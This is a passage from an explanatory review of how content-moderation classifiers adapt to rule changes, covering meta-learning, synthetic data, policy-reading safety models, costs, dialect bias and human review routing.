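Across eight languages, the method outperformed the strongest alternatives by more than 3% when transferring between languages and datasets. The gain is modest, and an overall score doesn't show whether the method flags fewer legitimate posts.

*Anomaly Detection in Human Language via Meta-Learning* (2025) treats detecting spam, fake news and hate speech as separate tasks. One of its methods, the prototypical network, averages the internal representations of a few examples from each class, then assigns a new item to the class with the nearest average. *Define Your Terms* (2024) applies the same family of methods to offensive speech. A platform could respond to a rule change by recalculating the averages from a few newly labelled posts.

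This only works if the representation contains what the new rule depends on. If a film's age never mattered in training, the network may have learned to ignore it, and no number of examples will then let the classifier separate permitted spoilers from forbidden ones. Success at moving between languages or existing datasets is also a poor guide to how well a classifier will handle next year's slang, so these studies are weak evidence that meta-learning can keep a moderation classifier up to date.

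### Turning a few new cases into training data

When moderators have found only a few examples of a new kind of abuse, a language model can write more. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) describes how Google generates images for its image classifier, starting with a policy definition, its exceptions and a few examples. A generator lists relevant topics, contexts, regions and image styles, then turns them into image descriptions and finally images. The developers inspect the results and revise the process.

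*GRAID* (Kazemi Rad, Purpura and colleagues, 2025) generates training examples of harmful text in two stages. A language model first writes examples under geometric constraints meant to cover the range of possible inputs. Several model agents then revise them to add variety and edge cases. Adding these examples improved classifiers on two benchmark datasets, but that doesn't show how well the method would work on abuse that moderators have only just discovered.

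Synthetic examples can also cause false positives. Suppose 200 posts contain a new slang term, and 20 of them are abusive. Adding 1,000 synthetic abusive posts with the term raises the abusive share from 10% to 85%. A classifier that relied on the term alone would then flag all 180 legitimate posts at a threshold of 0.5. Adding 1,000 synthetic legitimate posts with the term would lower the share to 46%, and the classifier would have to learn what else distinguishes the two groups. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes the same problem with real data, in research where words for social groups became false signs of toxicity because they appeared too often in abusive training examples.

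Adding many similar examples helps little. When Lu and colleagues filled 75% of CaseLaw's 40,000-case library with near-duplicates, its average F1 score fell from 83.8% to 69.5%, below the 72.3% it scored with only 5,000 cases. CaseLaw uses its examples for voting rather than training, but a synthetic dataset could have the same weakness.

When a rule changes, existing content may only need new labels. In *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026), three models recorded facts about each image, such as whether it showed a weapon or had a medical context, and a program then applied each policy to those facts. In the film example, the facts would be whether a post reveals an ending and when the film came out, and the program could relabel every post as soon as the forum changed its rule. Errors in the recorded facts would carry over to the labels.

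### Models that read the rules

A policy-reading classifier receives the current rules along with each post, so an operator can update it by editing the rules. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard works this way. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that the larger version matched the reference labels for every policy in a set on 46.3% of inputs, compared with 32.5% for the model it was built from. OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard.

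Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (*CoPE*, 2025) trained a smaller, 9-billion-parameter model to follow policies that contradict one another. They wrote strict and permissive versions of each policy and labelled the same posts under all of them, so the model couldn't succeed by memorising which posts were bad. A tool based on GPT-4 supplied most of the labels, and people reviewed cases where its verdict changed with the wording of the policy.

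CoPE had a precision of 89% and a recall of 93% on new English posts and policies about hate speech. GPT-4o caught fewer violations (78%), but a larger share of its flags were right (97%). CoPE was less reliable on harassment, where 31% of its flags were wrong.

A model can score well on average without following the policy it is given. Song and colleagues tested models on 265 images under different policies. Almost every image was allowed under one policy and blocked under another. The policy-shift score gives credit only if a model changes its verdict correctly between policies.

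| Model | F1 score | Policy-shift score | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 19.6 | 1.6 | 0.28 s |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20.6 | 4.8 | 0.27 s |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8 | 45.5 | 1.04 s |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.6 | 50.6 | 5.96 s |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 76.9 | 72.1 | 0.16 s |

PolicyShiftGuard-7B started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so the improvement came from training on matched pairs of policies and on randomly reordered policies. It was 86% accurate on policies like those in its training data and 70% accurate on new policies, compared with 78% for Gemini on the new policies.

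Li, Zhao and Xiao (*LPG*, 2026) deleted from the policy only the rule that a harmful example broke, so the correct verdict became "safe". DynaGuard, a specialised classifier that reads the policy, switched its verdict in 36% of cases. A general model with half as many parameters did so in 64%, or 82% when it reasoned first. Shuffling the rules also lowered DynaGuard's accuracy from 82% to 74%. An operator who edits a policy should therefore test whether the verdicts change as intended.

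*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) reports the fullest test on ordinary posts. The researchers labelled 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky, including 1,000 chosen at random, and gave several models Bluesky's policy. On the random posts, Gemini 3.5 had an F1 score of 0.60, compared with 0.22 for Bluesky's own moderation. Only 27 of those posts broke the rules. Gemini caught 18 of them but also flagged about 15 legitimate posts, while Bluesky's system caught 12% of violations and flagged no legitimate posts.

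No model flagged any of 1,000 posts from verified organisations, but those are easy cases. Among unmoderated posts that closely resembled ones Bluesky had acted on, Gemini flagged about one in nine legitimate posts. Giving models detailed rules instead of a bare list of categories helped, roughly halving the share of posts they flagged. Giving them past decisions instead of rules worked almost as well (an F1 score of 0.59), but took about three times as long and cost about three times as much with commercial models.

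None of these experiments updates a classifier and then tests it on posts from users who have seen the new verdicts. The rule-change tests reuse existing content, and the people who wrote the Reddit posts were not trying to get past the models in the study. This omission is serious because rewording a post usually takes little effort, and easy evasion favoured the spammer in earlier models. A classifier that reads the policy would let the operator respond sooner, but how much sooner is unknown.

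### Speed and cost

Majumdar and colleagues collected 1.14 billion Bluesky posts over ten months, or about 3.7 million a day. Running Gemini on their 4,000 test posts cost up to $49. At that price, checking every new post would cost about $46,000 a day. Gemma 4, an open model, processed about 49 posts with images a minute, so keeping up with new posts would take more than 50 copies running constantly.

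OpenAI says that safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total computing power in some recent launches. To limit this computation, it uses small, fast classifiers to choose which content the reasoning model examines. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) combines both functions in one model, with a quick mode for filtering and a slower one that explains its verdicts.

The fast classifier that filters content first limits what the whole system can catch. If it passes on 90% of violations and the second model recognises 90% of those, the system catches 81%. New wording could reduce the first figure to 50%, and the system would then catch only 45%, even if the second model were as accurate as before. Operators therefore have to keep the fast classifier up to date as well.

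### Unequal errors across dialects

Classifiers wrongly flag some groups of users more often than others. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* describes research in which classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English. Part of this bias came from the labels, because annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive if they knew its probable dialect. Retraining on more labels of the same kind could therefore preserve the bias. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found a related problem in reward models, which were about 4% less accurate on African American Language than on White Mainstream English.

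Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, found that a widely used toxicity model gave text in African American English scores 1.8 times as high on average, and points out that applying a threshold turns this difference into unequal removals. Suppose the log-odds of harmless posts are normally distributed with mean −3 and standard deviation 1, and that a dialect multiplies the odds by 1.8. A threshold of 0.5 would flag 0.14% of harmless posts in the standard dialect and 0.79% in the other, almost six times as many. A threshold of 0.12 would flag 16% and 34%, about twice as many. The higher threshold flags far fewer harmless posts but increases the ratio between the groups, so operators should check both the flag rates and their ratio after every update.

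### Which posts people should review

Platforms often send posts to a human reviewer when the classifier is uncertain. If a review costs 50 cents and a wrong decision does $10 of harm, review is worthwhile whenever the chance of error is above 5%. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) trains a second model to estimate when a language model's verdict is wrong, and takes such costs into account.

A classifier's confidence can be a poor guide to which posts need review. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) warns that models may be most confident about posts on which people disagree, such as satire and reclaimed slurs. If a model's estimated chance of error on satire is 2% but its actual error rate is 20%, a rule that sends posts to a reviewer only when the estimate exceeds 5% will send none of the satire.

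Disagreement between verdicts can help identify posts that a person should review. *Knowing When to Escalate* (2026) compares both the conclusions and the reasons of several model judges, and finds contested posts better than methods that use only the conclusions or the amount of disagreement. *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (2026) compares verdicts on the same content in plain English and in a mixture of languages, and sends the content to a person if the verdicts differ.

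Reviewers also need to see some posts that the classifier passed. In the random Bluesky sample, checking all of Gemini's flags would have corrected its 15 false positives but not found the nine violations it missed. A reviewer would have needed to read more than 100 unflagged posts, on average, to find one of these violations. Searching for posts similar to known violations is much faster, since 35% of the unmoderated posts most similar to ones Bluesky had already acted on broke its rules. But this search tends to miss abuse that looks unlike anything moderators have seen, so some of the reviewed posts should still be chosen at random.
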